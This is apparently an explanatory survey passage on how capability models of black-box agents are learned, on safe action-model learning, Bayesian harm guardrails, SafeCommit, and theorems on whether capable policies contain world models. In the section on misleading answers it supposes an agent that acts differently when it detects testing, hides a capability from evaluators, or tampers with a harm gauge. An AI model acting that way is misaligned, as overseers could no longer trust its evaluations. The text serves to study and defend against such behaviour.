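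2. It translates the records into the user's vocabulary and drops repetitions. A drive from the counter to the red table may fill thousands of lines with coordinates, but in the vocabulary only the robot's location changes.
3. It treats each remaining change as a candidate capability. The facts that became true or false are its first known effects. It then replaces particular objects with placeholders, so that driving to the red table and driving to another table can become one capability, driving from one location to another.
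4. It completes the descriptions by questioning the agent, entry by entry. This step is necessary because the records don't show everything. If a capability makes a fact true that was already true, for example, the record contains no change.

In the fourth step, the program questions the agent by giving it a series of states and asking it to reach each one from the last, using whatever planning or policy it has. The program can't use commands because the agent doesn't recognize instructions like "defeat the monster". To find out whether defeating the monster requires a living monster, the program shows the agent a state in which the monster is alive beside it, then the same state without the monster. If the agent gets from the first state to the second, the program discards the candidate that requires the monster to be dead already.

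Verma and colleagues also prove that the finished model is *maximally consistent* with the recorded runs. This means that it can account for every run, and that adding any further fact to a precondition or an effect would contradict some run of some agent that could have produced the same records. The theorem requires the same three conditions as realizability, which are fixed results, an adequate vocabulary and local connectivity (free movement between detailed states with the same description). It also requires full observation and an environment that doesn't change by itself.

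The test games include a harmless example of a coarse vocabulary. None of the named facts records which way the player is facing, although some keystrokes work only when the player faces a particular way. Local connectivity still holds because the player can always turn round, whereas leaving out the café robot's charge level breaks it.

### Four games and a user study

The four games take place on small grids. One is the *Zelda* game with the monster. In *Cook-Me-Pasta*, the player combines ingredients, some of which may be behind a locked door. In *Escape*, the player must push blocks into holes to clear a path to a piece of cheese, and in *Snowman*, the player must assemble three pieces in the right order. Larger grids required more questions.

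Verma and colleagues tested agents that followed policies the researchers had written by hand and agents that used A*, a standard search algorithm that finds a route whenever one exists. The A* agents can do whatever the game allows, so they are a weak test of whether the method detects the limits of a particular policy. The hand-written policies are more relevant, and they usually required more questions because the series of states in a question often didn't match how the policy worked, and the agent failed to follow it. A trained neural policy might fail this way more often, but the researchers didn't test one.

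Verma and colleagues ran a user study to test whether the learned descriptions help people predict what an agent can do. They recruited 108 people online and divided them equally into two groups. One group read descriptions of six learned capabilities of the *Zelda* player, such as picking up the key, while the other read descriptions of its keystrokes. Each participant then saw five pairs of pictures and chose the sequence of capabilities or keystrokes that leads from the first picture to the second.

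The researchers discarded 23 responses for poor quality and analysed 43 people in the capability group and 41 in the keystroke group, which leaves one person unaccounted for. The capability group gave more correct answers and was faster on all five questions, with statistically significant differences in speed.

The advantage is unsurprising, because a keystroke answer could be a string of ten or more letters that a participant had to trace across the grid, while the capability answers were shorter and written in words. The study didn't compare the learned descriptions with human-written ones, and participants didn't judge whether an action was safe.

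The 43 people in the capability group also matched each of the six descriptions to a short summary, and this result bears more directly on safety. All of them matched four descriptions correctly, but 9 percent misread "go next to the door" as "go next to a wall", and 16 percent misread "pick up the key" as "break the key". These readers came away with a false belief about what the agent does, even though the descriptions were correct.

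### Actions with several outcomes

Pick-item has three possible outcomes, which the methods described so far can't represent. QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation) extends the group's approach to uncertain outcomes, and the café robot example comes from that work.

A fixed list of instructions makes a poor question when outcomes vary. If the robot fails to grip the can, the next instruction, "take it to the dishwasher", makes no sense. QACE's questions are therefore small policies. One tells the robot to pick up an item if one is on the table and its arm is empty, to go to the dishwasher if it is holding an item, and to put the item in once it is there. Each question also specifies a starting state, a stopping condition, a maximum number of steps and a number of attempts, which was five in the experiments.

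QACE learns the model in two phases. In the first, it works out only the preconditions and possible outcomes, again by comparing candidates in pairs. Each question is a policy that leads to a disagreement between the two candidates whichever outcomes occur. A planner that handles uncertain outcomes generates these policies. In the second phase, QACE estimates the probability of each outcome by counting how often it occurs. If the robot lost its charge in 10 of 50 attempts, the estimate is 0.2.

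Verma and colleagues prove a theorem for each phase. For the first, they prove that if the user's vocabulary contains exactly the facts that the agent's true model needs, the list of outcomes is sound and complete, which they define as including every possible transition and no impossible one. For the second, they prove that the probabilities approach the true values as the number of attempts per question goes to infinity. This also requires *identifiable* effects, meaning that there is a state from which each outcome leads to a different state. Pick-item meets this condition because afterwards the robot is holding the can, has no charge, or is unchanged.

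The completeness claim needs care, because in the proof an outcome enters the model only after it has appeared in some run. Common outcomes are unlikely to be missed, since each capability comes up in many questions. By the paper's count, pick-item gets at least 50 attempts, and even if only half start from a state where it works, the chance of missing the drained battery is below half a percent. But an accident with a probability of 0.01 would fail to appear in 50 attempts about 60 percent of the time, and the model would then look complete without it.

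The estimated probabilities are also uncertain. After ten losses in 50 attempts, the true probability of a loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.33, so the owner can't yet tell whether the robot meets the limit of 0.25.

QACE learned from one small problem per agent, with at most seven objects, and its predictions were then tested on problems with twice as many objects. The five agents were the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driver, a first responder and a lift controller. For all five, the distance between the learned and the true probabilities was close to zero. Four of the agents also worked with GLIB, an earlier program that learns by setting itself varied goals. On these, QACE matched the final accuracy of the better-performing version of GLIB with at most 4 percent as many samples. GLIB was slightly faster only for the warehouse robot, which is simple to model.

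These results are strong for ordinary outcomes but are not evidence about rare accidents, since every outcome in the descriptions the paper prints has a probability of at least 0.1. QACE also had a better starting point than a customer would have, because the café robot's vocabulary came from the robot's own planning system.

### After an update

A capability model describes the agent as it was during the questioning. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) look for a way to bring an old model up to date with less work than starting again. Their example is a rover that could collect a rock sample whenever its battery was at least half full. After an update, it needs a full battery. The engineers who plan its missions don't know this and keep scheduling samples it can't take.

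The update changes five entries in the description of one action, so a program that relearned the whole model would ask mostly about entries that are still correct. Nayyar and colleagues' program compares the old model with a few observations of the updated agent and asks only about the entries that have probably changed. In their experiments, larger changes took more work to learn, but the method was much more efficient than learning from scratch.

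New abilities are easier to detect than lost ones. If the rover does something that the old model rules out, that single observation proves the model is out of date. A lost ability can go unnoticed, because the rover may never reach a state in which it would have needed that ability. Nayyar and colleagues describe two ways to detect the loss. The program can order the action directly and check whether it fails. It can also look at the length of the agent's plans, if someone can switch the agent to a mode in which it always takes the shortest route. If the rover then takes three steps where the old model predicts one, it has presumably lost the one-step route.

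In the café, this asymmetry favours the owner, who worries about what the robot has become able to do, because seeing an open cupboard once is enough to reveal a new ability. Somebody has to question the robot to find the lost abilities that worry the waiter. However, the method assumes that actions have fixed results, that observation is complete and that the vocabulary doesn't change. If an update teaches the robot to open doors and the vocabulary has no fact about doors, the updated model can't include the new ability.

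### Missing facts

Suppose the café owner's vocabulary lacked "has charge". A robot that had just lost its charge would look the same as one that had failed to grip the can, so QACE would merge the two outcomes into "nothing happens". The learned description would also imply that a robot with a dead battery can pick things up, because it could not list charge as a precondition. Verma and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. With a smaller vocabulary, they claim only that the model is sound, meaning that every precondition and effect it lists is real, so it could still omit the need for charge.

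If the robot answers the same question differently on different occasions, the vocabulary may be missing a relevant detail. The first program would miss this sign because, to save time, it stores each answer and reuses it when the question comes up again. QACE repeats its questions but treats any variation as chance. Suppose the robot could pick up upright cans but not cans on their side, and the vocabulary didn't distinguish the two. QACE would report a success rate that depended on how many cans happened to be upright in the simulator. An observer can guard against this by asking the same question from many detailed states that fit the same description and checking whether the failures cluster in similar states.

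Other researchers use language models to write the test problems. A prompt in *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) asks for planning problems that help an agent check and extend its own symbolic world model. A problem may aim to discover new structure, but its goal must use facts that the world model already contains, so a missing fact would have to show up as an unexpected result.

An adequate vocabulary would be hardest to supply for an agent that runs on a language model. For an agent that answers a shop's email, its tools could serve as the list of actions and a copy of the mailbox as the simulator. But a single sentence can make the agent respond quite differently to two messages that both fit the description "complaint from a customer", and nobody can list in advance all the sentences that matter.

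### Imperfect simulators and misleading answers

The programs question the agent in a simulator because they need to place it in arbitrary states and repeat dangerous attempts, and a customer wouldn't want a real robot's battery drained over and over for testing. The resulting model describes the agent in the simulated café. If the simulated battery never fails when the arm lifts something heavy, questioning won't reveal that the real one does. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the simulator carry over to the model and suggest verifying simulators separately. But that requires establishing a world model, which is hard for places full of people. QACE can also question an agent directly in the real world where mistakes do no harm, but its designers leave open how to tell when that is safe.

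An agent may also behave differently when someone questions it. The programs take a failure as evidence that the agent can't do something, but a refusal produces the same answer as an inability. After one misleading answer, a program may discard the true candidate for an entry and have no reason to return to it. Suppose the café robot has learned in training never to touch the cleaning cupboard in scenes that look simulated. The discovery program would then never record an open cupboard or propose the capability, and its list would wrongly reassure the owner. Conversely, an agent that is more careful or more capable in tests than at work would mislead the waiter.

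The experiments used planners, search algorithms and hand-written policies, so none of them tested an agent that could recognise when it was being examined. The remedies for lost abilities don't help with an agent that can, since the shortest-route mode works only if the agent really uses it. Asking the agent to predict its own behaviour doesn't help either. Verma and colleagues mention that an agent with its own simulator could answer this way, but the learned model would then reflect the agent's assessment of itself.

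The list can have gaps even if the agent is honest. In the four games, the recorded run for each test came from the agent's solution to one random instance, whose goal was a property the user had said was of interest. Something the agent could do but didn't need for that solution might never become a candidate. This suits a waiter asking about tasks he has in mind, but the owner needs to learn about tasks nobody thought of. She would have to add goals she hopes the robot can't reach, such as putting the bottle of drain cleaner on a table. She can also keep checking the list against records of the robot's ordinary work. A single real run that should be impossible under the model proves the model wrong, however the robot behaved under questioning. But she may learn of the missing ability only after the robot has used it.

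## Choosing actions when the model may be wrong

The café owner's record is finite however well she questions her robot, and models that fit it equally well can disagree about the next action. She still has to let the robot do some work. It could act only where all the circumstances of its past successes are present. It could consult several models and go by the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. Or it could act only if the action is safe in every situation it might be in, and look for more evidence when it isn't. Researchers have proved a guarantee for each of these rules, but each guarantee means giving up some useful work.

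### Requiring everything that held before

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider agents for which even one failed action is unacceptable, such as tiny robots that deliver a drug inside a patient's body. Such an agent can't learn by trial and error, so it must learn only from records of runs in which every action worked, perhaps because a human operator was in control.

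Their rule is to treat as a precondition every fact that held each time the action was seen to work, and as an effect every change that followed it. A "fact" here can also be that something is false. If the records show action a taking the world from state s to state s′, then

pre(a) = the intersection of all the sets s, and eff(a) = the union of all the sets s′ \ s.

Assume for now that pick-item has a fixed result, and that the records contain three pick-ups.

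| | Robot is where the item is | Arm empty | Has charge | Lights on | Terrace door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Afternoon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learned precondition | Required | Required | Required | Required | Not required |

This robot won't pick anything up in the dark. That makes sense only if it finds cans by camera rather than by touch, and we can't tell from the records which it uses. One recorded success in the dark would remove the requirement for light.

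The proof that plans made this way can be executed assumes that each action has a fixed result and that the records show the whole state without errors. It also assumes that the real preconditions are a plain list of facts that must all hold, and that the real effects are a plain list of facts that become true or false. Now take any state s in which the learned preconditions hold.

1. Every real precondition held each time the action worked, so it is on the learned list. It therefore holds in s, and the robot can carry out the action.
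2. Every learned effect is a change that someone observed, so it is a real effect.
3. Suppose the action has a real effect that is missing from the learned list. That fact was true after every recorded run, but no run showed it becoming true, so it was already true beforehand each time. It is therefore a learned precondition, it already holds in s, and the action doesn't change it.

The predicted next state is therefore the real one. The same argument applies to each later action, so it covers the whole plan. Step 3 shows that the extra preconditions also protect against effects nobody has seen. If picking up an item switched the lights on, records made only with the lights on would never reveal it. But the extra preconditions would also keep the robot from picking up an item with the lights off, which is the only time the effect would matter.

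"Safe" in this work means that the plan runs as predicted, so someone still has to check the predicted states against a safety specification. The learned model is an under-approximation. Such models are normally unsuitable for showing that an action is safe, because they can omit some of the action's possible results. Here each action has only one result, so the model can only omit the whole action in some situations, which makes the robot more cautious.

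### How many runs it takes

Stern and Juba's method learns about each combination of action and objects separately, so picking up a can at the red table and picking up a plate at the counter count as different actions. In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) learn one description of each action for all items and locations. They also prove that the rule can't be relaxed without more data, because any fact on the learned list is a real precondition in some model that fits the records, and that model may be the true one.

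Their sample bound limits how often the robot will refuse a task it could have done. Let N be the number of facts that could appear in the description of an action, added up over all actions. Suppose the robot should be unable to plan for at most a fraction ε of solvable tasks, and that this should hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Then it is enough to record

m ≥ (1/ε)(2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

runs. The proof counts models. Each fact can be required to be true, required to be false or left out of the precondition, and it has three similar options in the effect, so there are 3²ᴺ models. A model that would block more than a fraction ε of tasks survives m runs only if none of them contradicts it, which has a probability of at most e^(−εm). Multiplying the two numbers and requiring the product to be at most δ gives the bound.

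For a small delivery example with N = 6 and ε = δ = 0.05, Juba and colleagues calculate a bound of 324 runs. The café robot has three actions and five kinds of fact. With "lights on" as a sixth, N is 17 and the bound is 807 runs. Safety doesn't depend on the number of runs, since a robot that has seen none does nothing and is therefore safe.

The bound also assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If the café has recorded only daytime runs, another thousand of them won't make the bound apply to picking up cans at night.

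In experiments on twelve standard planning domains, the method recovered the exact model from one run in eleven domains and from two runs in the twelfth. That is far better than the bound, but the conditions were favourable because the learner considers only facts about the objects that an action names, which leaves few accidental regularities to rule out. To make the tests harder, Aineto and Scala (*Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, 2024) gave the actions extra parameters, which produced 10 to 30 times as many distinct demonstrations.

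The same restriction can make the learner miss a danger. Pick-item names a location and an item but no customer. If the robot can lift a can only when no customer is holding it, the learner won't list this condition, no matter how often it held in the records. The real model then doesn't have the assumed form, so the proof doesn't apply.

The guarantee also fails when an action's outcome is random. The real pick-item action drains the battery in a fifth of attempts. If none of the three recorded pick-ups drained it, which has a probability of about one half, the learned model predicts that the robot will always keep its charge. Juba and colleagues say that rules of this kind are inappropriate when outcomes are far from deterministic. They think that learning a safe model may be impossible in principle if observations also contain errors at unknown rates that differ between facts.

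### Keeping the most permissive model as well

The strict model is one end of a range. Aineto and Scala keep track of all the models that fit the records by storing the two ends. The permissive model, at the other end, allows an action in every state where at least one fitting model allows it, and its possible results include everything that any fitting model predicts. Aineto and Scala prove that, given the records, no model certain to contain only real transitions can allow more than the strict one, and no model certain to contain every real transition can allow less than the permissive one.

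A planner can use both the strict and the permissive model. A plan that works in the strict model will work in reality. If no plan for a task works even in the permissive model, then no plan exists and the robot can stop searching. If a plan works only in the permissive model, the task may or may not be possible, and it is worth asking a person.

The permissive model also learns from failures. If the robot fails to pick up a can in the dark and everything else is as usual, "lights on" must be a real precondition. In tests on four planning domains, with half the demonstrations held back for testing, the permissive model usually classified actions better early on, and the strict model overtook it as records accumulated. The score counted wrongly allowed and wrongly refused actions equally. For an agent that must never fail, only wrongly allowed actions matter, and the strict model never wrongly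 allows an action as long as the assumptions hold.

Sometimes the records rule out every candidate model. Suppose the robot attempts the same pick-up twice from the same recorded state, succeeding once and losing its charge once. No model in which the same action in the same state always has the same result fits both records. Aineto and Scala take this as a sign that the records contain errors or that the true model was never among the candidates. This warning is useful, but it comes only after the records conflict.

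### Going by the worst plausible model

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) allows outcomes to be random. It starts with a list of theories, each a complete account of how observations arise, and gives each a weight, its prior probability. After every observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The true probability of harm is unknown because nobody knows which theory is true.

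Suppose a customer leaves a loaded tray on the red table, heavier than anything the robot has lifted. The owner accepts a risk of at most 0.3 that the robot loses its charge there. There are two models to consider.

| | Weight | Risk of losing the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: a tray strains the battery no more than a can | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Model B: a tray strains it much more | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The average risk is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, which is under the limit. But the actual risk is either 0.2 or 0.8, and if B is true, the action's risk is far over the limit. A robot that goes by the worst plausible model uses 0.8 and leaves the tray where it is.

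The result then depends on whether B counts as plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight and keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Model B's weight is 0.1 and the combined weight is 1, so B stays if α is at most 0.1. With a higher α, only A is left and the lift passes.

The guarantee specifies how small α must be. Let p be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that one accepts. If α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

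true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

The proof relies on a limit to how far bad luck can lower the true theory's weight under Bayes' rule. The chance that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of this weight to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a one-in-ten chance of rising tenfold, buyers could expect to profit. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δp, which is more than α. In that case, the true theory is always among those kept, and the highest risk among them is at least as high as its own.

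If A and B started with equal weights and the owner wants 95 percent confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. At α = 0.02, the robot has to keep considering B until B's weight drops below 2 percent.

The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list with a weight above zero and that someone can calculate the weights exactly. It also needs data or a definition that connects the theories to harm. The observations don't have to be independent, which matters because a robot's own choices affect what it sees.

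Bengio and colleagues' second rule, for independent observations, uses the theory with the highest product of weight and risk. For the tray, the products are 0.18 for A and 0.08 for B, so the rule picks A and permits the lift. Its guarantee holds only once there is enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough. Without independence, dividing the same product by δp still gives an upper bound, but here that bound is 0.18/0.025 = 7.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

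### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a game with ten levers. Each lever has ten features, and the agent can see which are on. A lever's reward is the number of its "on" features that appear on a hidden list, plus random noise. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game, so the levers that tend to give the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and plays for up to 25 turns. Before each turn, a guardrail removes every lever whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit. If it removes all ten, the game ends.

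Over 10,000 games per setting, the results depended mostly on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail removed few levers and the machine exploded often. Lowering α to near 0 removed almost all the levers, which avoided explosions but kept the agent's earnings low. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average risk, sometimes earning less with more explosions and sometimes earning more with fewer. The rule based on products was about as restrictive as a very low α.

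These results cast doubt on the usefulness of the worst plausible model. Each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95 percent guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and the guardrail already blocked nearly everything when α was close to 0. The inequality held more often than the theorem guarantees, but for large α this was mostly because of harmless levers. The guardrail usually underestimated the risk of levers with a true explosion probability of 0.5.

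As with the café robot's cans, a limit on each action doesn't keep the whole run safe. With a limit of 0.1, the machine often exploded even when the guardrail had the true hidden list.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that can interfere with the record of harm. In the café, one theory might predict when the battery is empty and another when the gauge *reads* empty. While the gauge works, both theories fit the data equally well. If it fails, the recorded data will favour the theory about the gauge. Until then, with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay on the list. If the theory about the battery counts tampering with the gauge as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

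### From the bound to Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues list six obstacles to turning this bound into a working guardrail. However much data there is, some theories that fit it may still classify harmless actions as harmful. Calculating the weights is hard, and so is finding the most pessimistic plausible theory. A full theory of the world may be too large to handle, and definitions of harm in ordinary language are ambiguous. A neural network that estimates the risk will make mistakes, which an agent may learn to exploit.

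Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in Montreal in June 2025 to support his research programme. It proposes Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, the system will give probabilities instead of definite answers and will monitor autonomous agents. Bengio adds that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so the proposal needs a predictor on the scale of the leading AI systems.

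LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The predictor learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and estimates probabilities using the hypotheses that explain the most. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. Separate, auditable code takes any actions, and a guardrail withholds every answer it rates as too risky. The accompanying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argues mathematically that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. That argument concerns the predictor's honesty, but an honest predictor can still underestimate a risk, which is the problem the 2024 bound addresses.

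Scientist AI had funding in 2026 but, as far as public accounts show, no finished guardrail. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report from September, puts Canada's contribution at 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany's at 100 million euros. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a later magazine article, describes the system as still under development.

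### Acting only if every remaining possibility is safe

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) covers language-model agents that act on stored memories. In its example, an agent has to delete some temporary files and then send a note. The agent's memory lists a directory as disposable and a recipient as approved. Either entry may be wrong. The directory may now hold shared results, or an attacker may have planted the recipient's address.

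SafeCommit treats each of these possibilities as a world and lets the agent act only if the action is safe in every remaining world. It blocks the deletion because the results may be shared, and the note because the address may be planted. SafeCommit then looks for a probe, which is a check with few side effects, and picks the one expected to rule out the most blocking worlds for the effort it takes. Looking up who owns the directory would help, but asking the user "are you sure?" might not rule out any of them. If no probe is worth the effort or the budget runs out, the agent waits, refers the matter to a person or gives up.

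SafeCommit uses calibration to decide which worlds to keep. Each world gets a score for how badly it fits the evidence, based, for example, on the age and source of the memories. The designers take past cases in which the true world is known and find a cutoff that about 95 percent of the true worlds score at or below. In a new case, SafeCommit discards every world that scores above the cutoff. It can then allow an unsafe action only if it has discarded the true world. The probability of that is at most α = 0.05 if the new case is statistically like the past ones.

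Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulator with three to six worlds per episode, three possible actions, and probes that always return correct results. The figures are averages over ten runs of 4,000 episodes each.

| Method | Episodes ending in an unsafe action | Tasks completed | No action taken | Probes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
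| Check one world at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Decline if the best worlds score closely | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0 |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

Most of the improvement comes from making any check at all. A single random check cuts unsafe actions from 41.2 to 4.8 percent, and SafeCommit roughly halves the remaining rate. Its advantage over a random check is largest when memories contradict each other (1.2 against 8.2 percent) and small when an attacker has planted them (3.9 against 4.8 percent).

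The 5 percent limit applies to all episodes, including those in which the agent does nothing, so it does not guarantee that at most one action in twenty is unsafe. Without probes, SafeCommit acted in 47.2 percent of episodes, and about 5.3 percent of those actions were unsafe. The limit also covers only one decision. A 5 percent limit on twenty decisions together would require a limit of 0.25 percent on each.

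Besides calibration, the proof requires correct judgments about which actions are safe in which world. The true world must also still be among the retained ones when the agent acts, after it has used earlier results to choose its probes. Akewar and Ranjan assume this and name repeated decisions as an open problem. They present the simulator as a check of the mechanism, which they haven't tested on a deployed agent.

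### When the truth is not among the candidates

All three guarantees fail if nobody has listed the true possibility, but the omission shows up differently.

| | Safe action model | Worst plausible model | SafeCommit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be on the list | Every fact the action depends on | The true theory, with a weight above zero | The true world |
| Effect of leaving it out | A plan may fail | The highest predicted risk may be too low | The bound rises from α to α + β, where β is the chance of an omission |
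| Possible warning | Records that no model fits | None built in | None built in |

Bayes' rule can't add a theory that was left off the list, because a weight of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. With independent data, the weights concentrate on the listed theories that are closest to the truth overall. Like a model with high average accuracy, these theories can still be wrong about a rare accident. A robot whose two models both omit the carpet can become almost certain of one of them and still run out of battery on the carpet.

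When Akewar and Ranjan left out the true world in about 10 percent of episodes, unsafe actions rose from 2.6 to 10.1 percent, but the agent still never declined to act. The remaining worlds agreed with one another, which gave SafeCommit no basis for declining. More calibration wouldn't help, because it can only score proposed worlds. Separating β from α at least makes it clear that designers also have to audit the proposals, though nobody knows how large β is for a real agent.

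### Refusing, and finding out

Refusing to act isn't always harmless. Suppose the café's lights go out while the robot is at the red table, and it has only ever driven home with the lights on. Its safe action model then contains no way back, and if it waits there long enough, its battery runs flat. This problem doesn't arise in the bandit game, where a blocked agent stops playing, and SafeCommit relies on having a conservative fallback. A real robot needs a retreat it can still use when something unexpected happens, and someone has to establish before it sets out that it has one.

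The rules also differ in who takes the risk of learning more. Stern and Juba rule out experiments by the agent, so a person would have to steer the robot through a pick-up in the dark. Bengio and colleagues also want guarantees that don't depend on potentially harmful exploration. Avoiding such exploration can leave the robot stuck, because it may not lift the tray while model B is on the list, even though two lifts that leave the battery charged would be enough to remove B. Each such lift is four times as likely under model A as under B, so B's weight would fall from 0.1 to 0.027 after the first and to 0.007 after the second, which is below the cut-off of 0.02.

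SafeCommit proposes looking for an easy probe. For files and e-mail, reading a directory's owner or previewing a change is often enough. Physical robots have fewer such probes, because a robot may have to lift something to find out how much a lift strains its battery. The café robot can do that at its dock, where losing its charge breaks no rule. If a member of staff brings an equally heavy tray there, the robot can lift it twice in a row. The two models together give a 58 percent chance that the battery stays charged, in which case the robot may fetch the tray from the red table. This works only if a lift at the dock strains the battery as much as one at the table, so the robot should unplug first.

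## Whether a capable policy already contains a world model

So far the café owner has needed a world model in addition to the robot's policy, and someone has had to write or learn it. But the policy may already contain one. A robot that fetches cans all day, stays off the terrace and gets home before its battery dies seems to have learned how the café works, whatever the internal structure of its policy. If every capable policy contains a world model, the contrast between explicit models and black-box policies is shallow, and the owner only needs a way to extract the model. Researchers have been trying to prove versions of this claim about capable policies since 1970.

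### The good regulator theorem

A regulator, such as a thermostat, responds to changes in a system to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the system it regulates. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the 1970 paper has been cited over 1,700 times and that people still dispute whether it shows what it claims.

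In the proof, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response and Z is the outcome, which depends on both. The best regulator makes Z as predictable as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state, and these lead to different outcomes. It could make Z more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall, so it isn't the best regulator. All the responses a best regulator gives to a particular state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can always use just one of them. The simplest best regulator does this, which makes its response a function of the state, R = h(S).

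Conant and Ashby count the function h as a model of the system, but h can be constant. A robot that waits at its dock forever has a perfectly predictable location and responds in the same way to every state of the café, so it would count as a model of the café. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calls the paper's opening possibly "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He objects that making a model usually means working out the state of a system from information about it, and the theorem doesn't show that a regulator does this. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes his own version, which he proved for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of the system. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that Conant and Ashby's theorem and a similar principle from control theory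 define "internal model" so permissively that systems without one qualify.

If capable policies contain world models, "capable" has to mean more than being good at one task in one setting. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a fixed policy for one goal picks one of five actions in each state, which amounts to about 46 bits of information. The transition function of the same world consists of 2,000 probabilities, and 46 bits are too few to specify them.

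### Agents that cope with changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) ask in *Robust agents learn causal world models* what an agent must know to cope with changes to its environment. Their agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Before the agent decides, someone may change the environment by fixing a variable's value, shifting it or adding noise to it, and the agent learns which change took place. Its regret is the average utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment.

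Suppose the regret is at most δ after every possible change of this kind. Then, for almost all such tasks, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model, meaning a graph of which variables influence which, with a probability for each value v of a variable given its direct causes c. The recovered probabilities P′ satisfy

|P′(v | c) − P(v | c)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. With δ above zero, weak influences can drop out of the graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

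Suppose a program reads the robot's battery gauge every morning and bets on whether the battery will last the day. On cold mornings the gauge reads low and the battery often dies early. If the owner starts heating the storeroom, the program can keep betting well only if its policy reflects whether cold drains the battery or only affects the gauge reading. Records of cold and warm mornings may not be enough to tell which is true.

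The theorem applies to the bet only because the bet has no effect on the battery. It covers only decisions that don't influence anything else the utility depends on, so it applies to prediction and classification but not to a robot whose actions change the state of the café. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. The bibliography of *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper that claims this extension in its title, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

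### Agents that can pursue many goals

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without an internal one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that this fails for agents with a wide enough range of goals. This time actions do change the world. The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward, and it has to meet four conditions:

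- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- Its probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state.
- Every state is reachable from every other state.

The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually be at the red table, then in the next step hold the can", or a choice between several sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal of at most that depth

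P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · (highest probability that any policy achieves it).

The theorem states that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Longer goals reduce the error even for an agent that fails most of the time. If an agent succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible policy on goals of depth 1,700, its behavior determines a probability of 0.7 to within 0.05.

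By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that looks only one step ahead puts no limit on any single transition probability, even if the agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". The agent's choices reveal which action is best for each goal, but not how likely that action is to work. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were.

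### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof is a procedure that anyone with access to the policy could carry out. To find the probability that pick-item succeeds at the red table, a tester lets the robot choose between two goals, succeeding in at most k of ten tries or succeeding in more than k. Each goal prescribes a different first action, such as waiting for one and driving to the counter for the other, so the robot's first action shows its choice. The tester then raises k and notes the value at which the robot switches goals.

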